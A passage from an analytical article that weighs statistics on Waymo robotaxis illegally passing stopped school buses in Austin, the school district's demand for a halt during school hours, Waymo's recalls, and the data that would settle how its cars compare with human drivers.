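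By the time Waymo had received 19 citations, the Austin school district had mailed more than 6,700 to all drivers since August, so Waymo accounted for about 1 in 350. How its cars compare with other drivers depends on their share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, which nobody has published. If that share was more than 1 in 350, Waymo's citation rate would be lower than other drivers'. At 1 in 1,000, it would be nearly three times as high. For Koopman's figure to be right, the share would have to be about 1 in 3,500.

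A national comparison can give the opposite answer. School transport officials estimate from surveys that US drivers pass stopped school buses illegally 42 million times a year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the rate is roughly 18 violations per million miles driven during a 36-week school year. If Waymo drove 200,000 miles a week in Austin, its 1.5 violations a week would be 7.5 per million miles, less than half the human rate. But the national figure is an estimate of all violations, while Austin's count includes only those that cameras caught and police confirmed. Many of the national miles are also on freeways, where school buses don't stop.

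The violation rate depends just as much on what Peña means by "encounters". Suppose there are 5,000 encounters a week, of which 500 involve a bus with its lights flashing, and 50 of those 500 are in Austin. Then 1.5 violations a week are 0.03% of all encounters, but 3% of encounters with flashing buses in Austin, where cameras were monitoring the cars.

Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. About 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, but "The Waymos were not learning", he told The Texas Tribune (2026). The 98% is weaker evidence of human learning than it seems. If 7,000 citations fell at random on 500,000 drivers, more than 99% of those cited would receive only one, even if nobody learned. His criticism of Waymo is stronger because its cars all use the same driving software,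 so a successful correction should reach all of them.

### The request to stop near schools

On November 20, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) whether it had stopped or planned to, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo decided on the recall on December 2, after its safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass buses. At a meeting on December 4, Waymo again declined to stop operating during those hours, and the district says the company "disagreed with our risk assessment".

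Waymo had a reasonable argument against a halt of more than eight hours a day. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, or about one child for every 12 million violations. At 1.5 violations a week, Austin would have about 54 in a school year. Even if each were a thousand times as dangerous as an average violation, the city could expect about one death every two centuries. Waymo's overall crash record implies that there would have been about seven more injury crashes over the school year if passengers had taken 60,000 miles of trips a week with human drivers instead.

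That calculation treats the violations as ordinary. In one video, a car stopped for a student and then accelerated while the student was still in the road. Nobody outside the company knew why the cars did this, or whether the next release would make it worse. The children also did not benefit from taxi rides that were safer for other people.

The case against smaller restrictions is much weaker. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses. Either would have protected children while Waymo looked for the remaining causes, and would have cost the company less than a halt.

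Waymo accepted a similar restriction after problems around construction zones in 2026. It restricted freeway driving "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed", according to its recall filing with NHTSA. It began updating its software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25, although Sataua dates the gradual return to late July. The restriction protected people while it lasted, but the correction was again incomplete. In November, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after cars drove into another construction closure.

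In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. The fleet had received only an interim remedy when the company filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By the end of November, Waymo had issued two more recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

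### The data that would settle it

Waymo could publish, for each software version, how often its cars met a stopped bus with active signals and how often they failed to stop or left too early. Separate figures for each city would show whether the November release or a later one changed the rate. Waymo would also need to report the cause of each violation, so that investigators could distinguish the recalled fault from late braking, misread lights and wrong answers by remote staff.

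An outside reviewer could check Waymo's count of violations against Austin's cameras. If the company's records had flagged only 15 of 20 violations that the cameras caught, the records would probably also be missing violations in cities without cameras. Reviewers should also watch a random sample of drives past school buses that Waymo's software had classed as inactive. To assess remote assistance, they would need to know how many questions about school buses workers received and what share they answered wrongly.

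Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires someone to watch complete recordings from a sample of bus stops and count both the vehicles that waited and those that passed. On January 12, this would have added five violations by human drivers, and any drivers who waited, to the one violation by Waymo.

This would take far less driving than comparing deaths or serious injuries. By the rule of three, about 3,000 consecutive encounters with active buses and no violation would support a violation rate below 1 in 1,000. Peña mentions thousands of encounters a week. If only 500 of those involve active signals, the fleet would need six school weeks to reach 3,000, and Waymo would have to keep the relevant software unchanged for that long.
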